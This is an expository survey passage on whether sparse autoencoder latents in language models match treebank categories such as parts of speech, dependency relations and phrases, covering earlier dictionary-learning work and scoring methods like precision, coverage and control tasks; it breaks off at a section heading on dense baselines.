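# Whether sparse autoencoder features align with part-of-speech, dependency and constituency categories

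## Sparse autoencoders, treebanks and what a match between them would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a language model to find out what those states encode. It rewrites each state as a short list of active units drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of the units respond to something a person can name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention units for Arabic text, for citations in scientific papers and for the Golden Gate Bridge. Linguists describe text with much older categories, such as nouns and verbs, subjects and objects, noun phrases and clauses, which annotators have marked in corpora called treebanks. An SAE is trained without those labels, so if its units match nouns or subjects, that is some evidence that the language model organizes text roughly as grammarians do. If they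 do not match, the problem could be the SAE, the categories, or the expectation that the two should agree.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the original token embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The numbers in the vector at a given layer are the model's activations for that token. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 4,096 of them per token at each layer.

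There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to stand for a category such as nouns. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The working assumption behind SAEs is that a model encodes properties of text as directions in the vector space, that there are many more such directions than coordinates, and that only a few of them are active on any one token.

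The timing of information also matters for syntax. In models of this kind, attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carry it only from earlier tokens to later ones. In *The guitarist knew the song*, the activations at *guitarist* therefore depend only on *The* and *guitarist*. They may encode a prediction that a verb will follow, but *knew* itself has had no influence on them.

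### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector x at a time. Its encoder computes

z = σ(Ex + a)

and its decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + b.

The matrix E has one row for each latent, which is the name for a single unit of the dictionary, and there are many more latents than there are numbers in x. Each row produces a weighted sum of the numbers in x, to which the encoder adds an offset from a. The activation function σ then turns most of the results into zero. What comes out, z, is the sparse code: a very long list of values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder goes the other way. Column i of D is the direction dᵢ that belongs to latent i, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Suppose only latents 12, 907 and 5,310 fire on the word *song*, with values 4.0, 2.5 and 0.8. Then the reconstruction is

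x̂ = b + 4.0 d₁₂ + 2.5 d₉₀₇ + 0.8 d₅₃₁₀.

Training adjusts E, D, a and b so as to make a loss small over a very large number of activation vectors. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give its usual form, leaving aside some optional extra terms, as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. With a fixed dictionary size, an SAE that uses fewer latents per token generally has a higher reconstruction error.

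The main variants differ in how they keep the code sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the sum of the remaining values as its penalty S, which also shrinks values that should be large. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up this design at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes any value below it, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and makes each reconstruct x by itself, so the earliest latents have to cover general properties. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

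Dictionary sizes vary widely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. These SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with a target of roughly 10 to 150 active per token. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Nothing in the loss refers to grammar, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that the method needs only unlabelled activations. A latent for nouns will appear if using one of the few active slots for "noun" lowers the loss more than using it for something narrower, which is not guaranteed. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own entry, but it would be "completely structure-less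 and uninteresting". Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a dictionary contains grammatical categories, or categories of any kind.

Terminology varies between papers. Peng and colleagues call a unit of the SAE a feature and the property it responds to a concept. McDougall and colleagues call the unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the property that the language model supposedly represents. The second usage suits a question about grammar better, because one can discuss a latent without having decided that it represents anything.

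### One sentence, annotated three ways

Universal Dependencies (UD) is an annotation scheme that aims to describe all languages with one set of labels. It is also a fast-growing collection of treebanks. De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, counted 183 treebanks for 104 languages, and Mikulová, Štěpánková and colleagues (2026), in *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC*, count 319 for 179. UD gives *The guitarist knew the song* the following tags and dependency relations.

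| Word | Part-of-speech tag | Depends on | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | guitarist | det |
| guitarist | NOUN | knew | nsubj (subject) |
| knew | VERB | nothing | root |
| the | DET | song | det |
| song | NOUN | knew | obj (object) |

Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, and every word gets exactly one. Under its *Morphology* guidelines, annotators give a word's typical behavior, as a dictionary would record it, priority over its role in an unusual sentence. In *He pronounced 'precede' in a funny way*, the word *precede* is still a VERB, although it appears where a noun would normally go. A latent that tracked the word's role in that sentence would not match the treebank's tag, but it would not obviously be wrong.

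A dependency relation is a labelled arc from one word, the head, to another, the dependent. Universal Dependencies lists 37 such relations. Every word except the root has one head, so the arcs form a tree. The Universal Dependencies *Syntax* guidelines treat function words, such as articles and prepositions, as dependents of content words. This rule is a convention, and the Prague Dependency Treebank of Czech, from which Mikulová and colleagues convert their data, instead makes prepositions the heads of the nouns that follow them. The arc between a preposition and its noun therefore points in opposite directions in the two schemes.

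The third kind of annotation divides the sentence into phrases, or constituents, which contain smaller phrases:

(S (NP The guitarist) (VP knew (NP the song)))

Here S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Phrases and arcs overlap a good deal. Covington (2001), in *A Fundamental Algorithm for Dependency Parsing (with corrections)*, notes that any word forms a phrase together with its dependents, their dependents and so on. The table above therefore gives the phrases *The guitarist* and *the song*. But *knew* and everything that depends on it make up the entire sentence, including the subject, so the verb phrase *knew the song* is not a phrase in the UD tree under this definition. De Marneffe and colleagues accept this kind of loss because they designed the tree to show which participants go with which predicate, not to reproduce every phrase inside the sentence.

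A latent has one value on each token, whereas a tag belongs to one word, an arc joins two words, and a phrase covers a span. Comparing latents with tags is therefore fairly direct, except where a model splits a word into several tokens. Comparing them with arcs requires deciding where a subject latent should fire. On *guitarist*, the model does not yet have the verb, so a latent there can at best mark a likely subject. On *knew*, the model has both words, but a latent there marks a verb that has a subject rather than the subject itself. The object is easier because *song* comes after its verb. Phrases are harder still, because a noun-phrase latent might be expected on every word of the phrase, on the first, or on the last. The word *song* ends the inner noun phrase, the verb phrase and the sentence, so a latent that fires there could be responding to any of the three.

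### Four possible outcomes

Using nouns as the test case, a comparison between latents and a treebank could come out in any of these ways:

1. One latent per category. A single latent fires on *guitarist*, on *song* and on every other noun, and on nothing else.
2. A group of latents per category. No latent covers nouns alone, but several do so together, perhaps one for occupations, one for works of art and one for plurals.
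3. Latents tied to single words. One latent fires on *song* and another on *guitarist*.
4. Latents that cut across categories. A latent fires on *guitarist* and *song* because both have to do with music, and it fires on the verb *sang* and the adjective *melodic* as well.

One dictionary can show all four. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on *she*, *her*, *girl*, *Lily* and *Sue*. It is clearly interpretable as "female", but it covers pronouns, common nouns and proper nouns. In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, a separate latent fired on *Lily*, and the general one no longer did (an instance of feature absorption).

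The outcomes are also easy to confuse on a small sample. In the example sentence, a latent for the word *the* behaves exactly like a latent for determiners, and the music latent looks like a noun latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the criterion for telling them apart. A grammatical feature should persist when the words change but the grammar does not, while a lexical feature need not. If *a* or *this* replaces *the*, for example, a determiner latent should still fire.

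That criterion is harder to apply to small, closed classes. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, compared UD tags with the latents of an SAE for Llama 3 8B. They warn that when a category consists of a handful of fixed word forms, a few latents for those forms can cover it without any abstraction. They also found latents that respond to the first token of a text whatever its part of speech, and so clearly cut across the categories.

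A single latent for all nouns would have to fire on more than a tenth of the words in most English text, because common nouns alone are that frequent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000, or under eighty, fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and that latents this frequent tended to be harder to interpret than the rest. McDougall and colleagues add a penalty on very frequent latents, although they also train with nested dictionaries, which should favor general ones. Rare categories such as interjections or numerals avoid this problem because their latents would fire less often. A failure to find one latent for NOUN may therefore reflect how researchers trained the SAE as much as how the language model treats nouns.

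Matches between a category and a group of latents need the most care, because enough single-word latents can cover any set of words, even those beginning with *s*. A group is evidence about grammar only if it has far fewer latents than the category has words, or if it also covers words in the category that weren't used to choose it.

### Minimal pairs, ablation and steering

In ordinary text, grammar correlates with vocabulary, topic and position, so counting which latents fire on which labels cannot fully separate them. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested. Often one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, as in *The guitarist knows the song* and *The guitarist know the song*. A latent that responds to subject-verb agreement should activate differently on these two sentences, while a latent for music should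 activate similarly on both.

Even a latent that passes such a test may have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers edit the latent while the model is running. Ablation sets its value to zero, and steering raises the value or fixes it at a chosen level; in both cases the measurement is the change in the model's output. Peng and colleagues recount the best-known example of steering, in which Anthropic's manipulation of one direction made a chatbot bring the Golden Gate Bridge into every response. Lamsiyah and colleagues write such edits as

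x′ = x + D(z′ − z),

where z′ is the edited code. The point of this form is that it leaves in place whatever part of x the SAE failed to reconstruct. Someone who fed the edited reconstruction back into the model instead would measure the edit and the reconstruction error together. An ablation that changes nothing is still hard to interpret, since the model may reach the same output by another route.

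## Earlier dictionary learning on word embeddings and BERT

Researchers were splitting word representations into sparse sums of learned directions well before they trained SAEs on large language models. They started with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. The best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, typically produce 300 numbers per word. The word *drink* has the same vector in *a cold drink* as in *they drink tea*, so a sparse code built from that vector can't distinguish the noun from the verb.

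### Sparse codes for word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, took four published sets of word vectors and searched for a dictionary D and a code aᵢ for each word i that together minimize

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖².

Here xᵢ is the word's vector, ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in its code, and the last term stops the directions in D from growing very long. This is nearly the SAE loss, but the method, called sparse coding, has no encoder. It finds each code by optimization, whereas an SAE computes it in one pass. The dictionary for the GloVe vectors had 3,000 directions, and 91 percent of the values in the codes were zero. This leaves about 270 active units per word, more than current SAEs typically use per token. Another version allowed no negative values and then set every positive value to one, so each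 unit was either on or off for a word.

Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to check whether people could interpret the units. Judges saw four of a unit's top words and one word that scored low on it, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 57 percent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 percent with the sparse ones.

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) then replaced the optimization with a sparse autoencoder, which had 1,000 units and was trained on the vectors of 15,000 words. On GloVe vectors, its units scored 68 percent on word intrusion, against 23 percent for the original dimensions and 28 percent for the method of Faruqui and colleagues, who had reported 71 percent for that same method. One likely reason for the gap is that Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary, which may not represent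 the rest, while Subramanian and colleagues chose dimensions at random.

Word intrusion also measures any kind of coherence, and much of the coherence here was topical. One group of words that Faruqui and colleagues picked at random from the binary codes contains *hot*, *fresh*, *fish*, *1/2*, *wine* and *salt*. A judge would easily spot an intruder among them because they all relate to cooking, even though they include adjectives, nouns and a number.

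The test closest to syntax was noun phrase bracketing. A classifier receives the vectors of a three-word phrase from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus annotated with phrases, and decides which two words belong together, as in *local (phone company)* or *(blood pressure) medicine*. Faruqui and colleagues raised accuracy from 77.9 to 82.3 percent by sparsifying GloVe. When Subramanian and colleagues ran the same method, accuracy fell from 73.1 to 70.3 percent, though their own autoencoder reached 74.9. In their tests with word2vec, both sparse methods did worse than the original vectors. Subramanian and colleagues kept only 17,000 words and used zeros for the others, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A classifier could do well at this task by learning which word pairs are common compounds, without any unit that stands for a phrase.

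Subramanian and colleagues also varied the number of units. The units became less coherent with 500 and more coherent with 2,000 or more, but the larger codes did much worse on the classification tasks. They note that in the limiting case, a code with one unit per word would be perfectly interpretable. Such a code would contain no grammar, so ease of interpretation is not a good criterion for choosing a dictionary to study grammatical categories.

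### Units for tense and degree

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found some grammatical units in GloVe, including one whose top words were superlatives such as *strongest*, *funniest* and *largest*, and another for the past tense. The vector for *won* broke down into units for matches, awards, sports and the past tense. Adding four times the superlative direction to the vector for *good* gave a vector whose nearest word was *best*. GloVe has no access to spelling, so the superlative unit must come from the contexts in which superlatives occur.

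Universal Dependencies has no separate part-of-speech tag for superlatives or past-tense forms. Both are narrower than its tags, so these units are closest to the outcome in which several units share a category. The evidence for the superlative unit is its top words and its values on chosen examples, so it is unclear how many superlatives it misses.

Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, could not isolate grammar using a dictionary of 3,000 existing word vectors. Each unit in this dictionary corresponds to a word, so the code for *carbon*, for example, begins with 0.79 times *nitrogen*. In preliminary experiments, each unit mixed grammar with meaning. Templeton therefore built eleven grammatical directions by hand, for instance by averaging the vectors of all nouns, and removed them from the other units. The mixing is not very surprising, because the units were vectors for nouns, verbs and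 adjectives, which already contain grammatical information. A learned dictionary can include directions that don't correspond to any particular word. The hand-built directions also failed to match grammatical categories exactly. *Carbon* scored −0.21 on the noun direction and 0.16 on the adjective direction, perhaps because Templeton had made the directions perpendicular to one another, which changes what each one measures.

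### A tagger with sparse codes as its only input

The largest comparison with treebanks from this period is in Berend's *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2017). Berend started from public 64-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia in many languages and learned a dictionary of 1,024 directions for each language. He then kept only the active units in each word's code and their signs. For example, a code with 0.7 on unit 12 and −0.3 on unit 480 became the pair +12, −480.

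The tagger's only inputs were these indicators for the word and its two immediate neighbors. It did not use the word itself, its suffix or its capitalization. The tagger was a conditional random field, which learns a weight for each combination of indicator and tag and for each pair of adjacent tags, then picks the highest-scoring sequence of tags for the whole sentence.

Berend first used twelve treebanks, for Bulgarian, Danish, German, English, Spanish, Hungarian, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Slovene, Swedish and Turkish, with their tags converted to a common set of twelve. Average accuracy was 94.44 percent, ranging from 85.93 for Turkish to 97.20 for English. The same tagger with the original dense vectors averaged 91.17. Berend also compared the sparse codes with hand-designed inputs and cut the training data to 1,500 and then 150 sentences per language:

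| Input to the tagger | 150 sentences | 1,500 sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes | 84.83 | 91.90 | 94.44 |
| Words and word combinations | 70.28 | 85.05 | 90.77 |
| The same, plus prefixes, suffixes and other character information | 81.07 | 91.82 | 95.75 |

The 150 sentences are 1.2 percent of the training data. With them, the tagger reached 84.83 percent accuracy, compared with 94.44 percent with the full data. Berend's headline figure of 89.8 percent is the ratio of these two accuracies.

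Berend then moved to Universal Dependencies, with 33 treebanks for 29 languages. On the 20 treebanks for which every method had results, sparse codes averaged 93.15 percent, word identities alone averaged 89.05, and the two combined averaged 93.73. The weakest results were for Ancient Greek, at 67 and 70 percent, where he had to use Modern Greek vectors that covered less than half of the words in the text.

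The small-data result is good evidence that the units group words in a way that helps with part-of-speech tagging. After training on 150 sentences, the tagger has not seen most of the words in the test data, and it can tag them only because they share units with words it has seen. The advantage over dense vectors is harder to interpret. The dense tagger had 64 numbers per word to weight, while the sparse one had 1,024 units, each with two possible signs, so some of the gain may come from having more weights.

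The tagger can identify nouns without a unit that fires only on nouns. It adds up weights over all the active units of three words, so dozens of units that are each weakly associated with nouns would work as well. The neighboring words also provide information that a word's own code lacks. *Drink* has the same code in every sentence, so if the tagger marks it as a verb after *to* and as a noun after *a*, the distinction comes from the neighboring words and tags.

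Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, had come closer to examining single units. They counted which words stood immediately before and after each of 10,000 English words, then applied independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent components and tends to give each word only a few strong ones. For each pair among 58 tags from the Brown corpus, a tagged collection of English texts, they looked for the two components that best separated the words with one tag from the words with the other. They concluded that the components reflect linguistic categories, and do so more clearly than those from an older method, singular value decomposition. Their score is generous, however, because they chose the best components separately for each pair of tags, so the components that separate nouns from verbs could differ from those that separate nouns from adjectives.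 They also did not expect components and tags to match one to one.

They deliberately chose immediate neighbors, because counting words over a whole document hides nearly all grammatical information. Berend similarly found that vectors trained on a window of two words on each side generally gave better tagging than vectors trained on a window of ten. How much grammar a dictionary contains therefore depends partly on the vectors used to learn it.

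### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

A static code can represent several senses of a word. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found units for technology, fruit, dessert and organisms in the code for *apple*. But the code is the same in every sentence. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word from the text on both sides of it. *Sparsity Makes Sense* (Berend, 2020) applied sparse coding to contextual vectors of this kind. In another test of whether codes help a tagger, the sparse codes outperformed the dense vectors at part-of-speech tagging on four treebanks.

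In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained one non-negative dictionary on vectors from all the layers of a 12-layer BERT. They reasoned that the same directions should recur at different depths because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it. For each dictionary unit, they averaged its 1,000 largest values at each layer and noted the layer where the average was highest.

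Units that peaked early mostly picked out one sense of one word. The best-documented one responds to *left*. At layer 0 it fires on *left his family*, *left wing* and *left hand*, but at layer 4 its top 1,000 examples all use *left* to mean departing. Yun and colleagues checked this unit against the part-of-speech tags of the Brown corpus. A classifier given only the unit's value at layer 4 distinguished the verb *left* from other uses of the word with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned for tagging.

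That is a remarkable result for a single unit, but the unit represents one sense of one word, not verbs in general. This makes it even narrower than a unit that represents a single word. Some of the other labels are less certain. Yun and colleagues describe another early unit as the noun *light*, but its top examples include *light-brown* and *light-industrial*.

Sentence patterns appeared in the middle layers. One unit responded to lists of nouns: 8 percent of its 200 strongest examples fitted that description at layer 4, 98.5 percent at layer 6 and all of them at layer 8. Another responded to strings of adjectives, and Yun and colleagues tested it by replacing the adjectives in a review. The unit had a value of 9.5 when the review called an album *exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun*, 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, and 6.2 with neutral words such as *natural*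 and *electronic*. On an unrelated sentence its value was zero. The response therefore largely persists when the words change, but the drop for neutral words suggests that it also depends on the vocabulary of reviews, where most of the unit's top examples come from.

Labels for later units raise the same doubt. One unit at layer 10 is labelled "past tense", and its examples are past-tense verbs, but nearly all of them are about magazines ranking songs, critics describing albums or companies releasing them. Another is labelled "attributive clauses" (relative clauses, such as *which seats 19*), but many of its examples more specifically describe the second of two parallel items, such as the second of two disease stages or a player's score after his teammate's. One of these examples, which gives the median income of women after that of men, contains no relative clause.

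Yun and colleagues use "long-range dependencies" to mean patterns such as repeated stretches of text and the opening of a biography, not the dependency relations annotated in treebanks. None of the units they describe marks a subject or an object.

### From these dictionaries to SAEs

Most of the method carried over to SAEs, including the practice of naming units from their strongest examples. Those examples can show that a unit's highest values fall on noun lists, but not how many noun lists the unit misses or which inputs produce its weaker values.

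Earlier dictionary learning gave common words less weight than SAE training usually does. Faruqui and colleagues and Subramanian and colleagues counted each vocabulary word once, and Yun and colleagues reduced the influence of frequent words when they updated their dictionary. An SAE usually trains on running text, where *the* counts every time it occurs. A determiner unit would do little to lower the loss over a vocabulary of 15,000 words, of which only a few dozen are determiners, but it could lower the loss a good deal over running text. The absence of such a unit from an older dictionary is therefore weak evidence that SAEs lack one.

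The BERT results transfer imperfectly for a different reason. BERT's vector for *which* can already reflect the clause that follows. Researchers now train most SAEs on left-to-right models, where a unit for the same pattern may fire only at a later word.

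## How agreement between latents and treebank labels is measured

To compare latents with treebank labels, researchers run the treebank's text through a language model, pass one layer's activations through an SAE, and record which latents fire on each word. They then score how well the firing matches the labels. Bondielli and colleagues did this with GUM, an English UD treebank of 14,353 sentences and 252,284 words and punctuation marks. The data form a table with a row for each word and a column for each latent, and most entries are zero. Of the 131,072 latents in their SAE, 130,246 fired at least once.

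### Matching tokens to words

A tokenizer may split one treebank word into several tokens, each with its own active latents. Bondielli and colleagues match tokens to words by character position and keep only the leftmost token when several belong to one word. A token covering characters s to e belongs to a word covering characters t₁ to t₂ if the two spans overlap (s < t₂ and e > t₁). One token can also belong to two words. UD treats *cannot* as the auxiliary *can* plus the particle *not*, so if the tokenizer leaves *cannot* whole, both words get the same latents.

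Bondielli and colleagues chose the leftmost token because the word's identity first becomes available there, and because averaging over tokens might dilute the relevant activations. But if a tokenizer splits *unhappiness* into *un*, *h* and *appiness*, the activations at *un* in a left-to-right model can't reflect the ending that makes the word a noun. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models assemble a split word at its last token. In Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier could tell real words from shuffled ones with 89 percent accuracy at the last token, but only 61 percent at the one before it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports a related effect in Llama 3 8B, the model Bondielli and colleagues used, where information about the individual tokens fades in the early layers at a split word's last token.

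The last token may also fail to represent the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split *advanced* in two artificial ways. After *ad* + *vanced*, Llama 2 7B predicted much the same next words as after the unsplit word. After *advance* + *d*, it predicted *raft* and *iet*, as if *d* had started a new word such as *draft* or *diet*.

The choice of token matters more for some languages and labels than for others. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine ways of combining a word's tokens in two multilingual models. With one of these models, accuracy in classifying the case of Finnish nouns was 33.0 percent using the first token and 90.7 percent using the last. The choice mattered less for part-of-speech tags, and the tokenizers split only 14 to 17 percent of English words. Both models process text in both directions,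 so even the first token's activations can reflect the whole word. The loss could be larger in a left-to-right model, where the first token's activations can't reflect the tokens after it. It would also mainly affect rare words, which are mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and names, so using the first token may make those categories look more fragmented than they are.

Averaging over a word's tokens leaves long words with more active latents than short ones, because a latent that fires on any one token has an average above zero. Counting every token separately gives split words extra weight. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) counted tokens this way in *A Universal Vibe?*, a study of slang in Gemma 2 9B, so each Hebrew or Russian slang word contributed nearly two observations on average, compared with about one for each English word.

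### Scoring one latent

The simplest score treats a latent as a yes-or-no classifier, so that firing means "noun" and silence means "not a noun". Let TP be the number of nouns it fires on, FP the number of other words it fires on, and FN the number of nouns it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a latent that never fired would be right about every word that isn't a noun.

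In an invented text of 1,000 tokens, 200 are nouns. One latent fires on 60 tokens, all of them nouns. A group of four other latents counts as firing when at least one of them fires, and it fires on 190 nouns and 150 other tokens. The last row of the table shows a latent that fires on every token.

| | Nouns | Other words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 60 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
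| Group of four | 190 | 150 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fires on every token | 200 | 800 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The group has a higher F1 than the single latent, but neither is plainly a noun feature, and judging which is closer to one requires examining the missed nouns and the false alarms. The single latent fires only on nouns but misses 140 of them. It might stand for occupations, plurals, or a handful of words that the text repeats. The group finds almost every noun, but 150 of the words it fires on, or 44 percent, are not nouns. If those words are mostly articles and adjectives next to nouns, the group may be tracking noun phrases. If they are a random mixture, the group may just contain one or two latents that fire very often.

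*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) recommends looking at precision and recall separately for this reason. High precision with low recall suggests that a unit represents something narrower than the label. The reverse suggests something broader, or several unrelated things. The paper studied neurons, the language model's own units, but the same reasoning applies to latents. In Pythia 6.9B, a neuron with high recall for passive verbs also fired on neighboring prepositions and on some participles that modify nouns. Another neuron, with high precision for verbs, fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Kialy and colleagues report a real latent similar to the single latent in the table. It detected slang with a precision of 0.966, a recall of 0.240 and an F1 of 0.384.

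The SAE itself can also produce these patterns, in two ways described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). Absorption lowers recall, as when the general "female" latent stopped firing on *Lily*. Hedging happens when the dictionary is too small to give two correlated features separate latents, so the latent for one feature mixes in part of the other. Hedging is likely to lower precision here, since nouns correlate with determiners and adjectives in almost any text. No dictionary size avoids both problems, because absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries and hedging gets worse in smaller ones.

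Precision also depends on how common the category is in the test data. Suppose a latent fires on 90 percent of interjections and 5 percent of other words. At those rates, its precision is 0.82 if interjections make up 20 percent of the data, but 0.15 if they make up 1 percent. Gurnee and colleagues set the share of positive examples to 20 percent for their grammatical labels, so their precision and F1 values are not comparable with those from running text.

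The score also depends on the choice of negative examples. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the underlying text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. For verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues drew the negative examples only from other verbs, because otherwise a neuron for verbs in general could be mistaken for a past-tense neuron.

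### Scoring several latents together

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k latents. It computes

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

for each word, where the z values are the activations of the chosen latents, and predicts "noun" if the result is above zero. Training finds the weights w and the offset b. The hard part is choosing the latents, because there are far too many possible sets to try them all. A common shortcut gives latent j the score

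|average of zⱼ on nouns − average of zⱼ on other words|

and keeps the k latents with the highest scores. Researchers then vary k. If a probe with k = 1 does almost as well as one with k = 100, a single latent carries most of the information. Sparse probing of this kind is part of *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, but the 35 tasks in it concern matters such as professions, product reviews and programming languages.

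A high score that needs several latents is hard to interpret. In an example about athletes from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe might need five units because each covers one sport, so only one should fire on any given athlete. It might also need several because the property is a combination, such as being alive, being female and playing soccer, so they should fire together. Checking which units fire on the same words can distinguish these cases.

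Probe weights can also be negative, so a probe for nouns can do well partly by ruling out tokens that activate latents for determiners, verbs and punctuation. A good k-sparse probe therefore does not show that there are k latents for nouns.

Bondielli and colleagues avoid this by keeping only positive weights. For each category, they train a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then rank the latents by weight. The coverage of category c by its top k latents is

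Cov(c, k) = (tokens of c on which at least one of the top k latents fires) / (all tokens of c).

They then find the smallest k for which coverage is at least 0.95. In the invented example, the group of four just reaches that level.

Coverage is the recall of the whole group, so it can't fall as k grows. Precision affects it only through the ranking, which favors latents that help distinguish the category from others. The smallest k may be larger than the number of latents needed. If the second latent on the list fires on the same nouns as the first, it adds nothing to coverage but still counts toward k. Weights also depend on the scale of the activations, so a latent whose values are usually small may get a large weight for that reason alone. This makes k a rough measure of how scattered a category is, given one way of ranking the latents.

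### Overlap between categories

A group that covers 95 percent of nouns may also fire on most adjectives. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues build a matrix with an entry for every pair of categories:

M(c, c′) = share of tokens of category c on which at least one latent from the group for c′ fires.

The diagonal entries M(c, c) are each group's recall, and the off-diagonal entries are false-alarm rates. Each entry is a fraction of one category's instances, so a low false-alarm rate on a common category can still mean many false alarms.

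They then compute a distinctiveness ratio,

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′),

where the sum runs over the groups for all categories, including c itself. They explain a value of 1 as meaning that the group for c fires only on tokens of c. The formula measures something else, namely how rarely the other groups fire on tokens of c. An invented treebank containing only nouns and adjectives shows the difference:

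| Tokens | Noun group fires | Adjective group fires | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Adjectives | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Nouns get a perfect score even though the noun group also fires on 60 percent of adjectives, while adjectives get a low score even though their group fires only on adjectives. Dividing by the column sum instead of the row sum would measure what the explanation describes, and would give 0.61 for nouns and 1.00 for adjectives. Both versions are useful, but they measure different things. With 17 categories, D would be about 0.06 if every group fired equally often on every category.

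### Random labels and memorized words

A classifier with thousands of latents to choose from could score highly by learning each word's usual tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this, in which each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, *song* might always be a determiner and *knew* always a number. A classifier can learn these tags only by recognizing individual words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

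A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an older language model, had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Its high accuracy on random tags shows that it could have done nearly as well on the real ones by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang also made a version of the random-tag test for dependencies, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence.

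Bondielli and colleagues ran the control on part-of-speech tags and found a clear gap. This rules out memorization of unrelated words as the full explanation, but lexical information could still produce the gap. A latent for occupations helps a probe recognize nouns, because nearly all words for occupations are nouns, but it doesn't help with the control's random tags, which differ from one occupation to the next. The probe could therefore be highly selective while using only latents for word meaning.

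The control also simplifies language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control gives *love* only one tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. Accuracy on the random tags also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations, and not only on the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights.

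Ambiguous words provide a stricter test. Kialy and colleagues used only words with both a slang and a literal meaning, such as *sick* and *fire*, so the word alone could not show which meaning was intended. The same design would work for part of speech, using words like *drink* that can be a noun or a verb, but it leaves out the many words that have only one tag.

### Why a dense baseline is necessary

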